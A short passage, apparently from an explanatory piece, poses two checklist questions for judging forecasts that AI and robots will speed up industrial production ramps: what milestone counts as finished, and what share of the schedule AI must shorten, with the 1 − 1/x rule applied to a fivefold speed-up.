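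- **What does the forecast count as finished?** First production, volume production and sustained output at rated capacity can be years apart.
- **What share of the time would AI have to affect?** To make a ramp x times faster, AI and robots must speed up at least 1 − 1/x of the original schedule. A forecast of a fivefold speed-up therefore has to explain how they would shorten at least 80 percent of it, and by how much more if they cannot reduce that part to zero.
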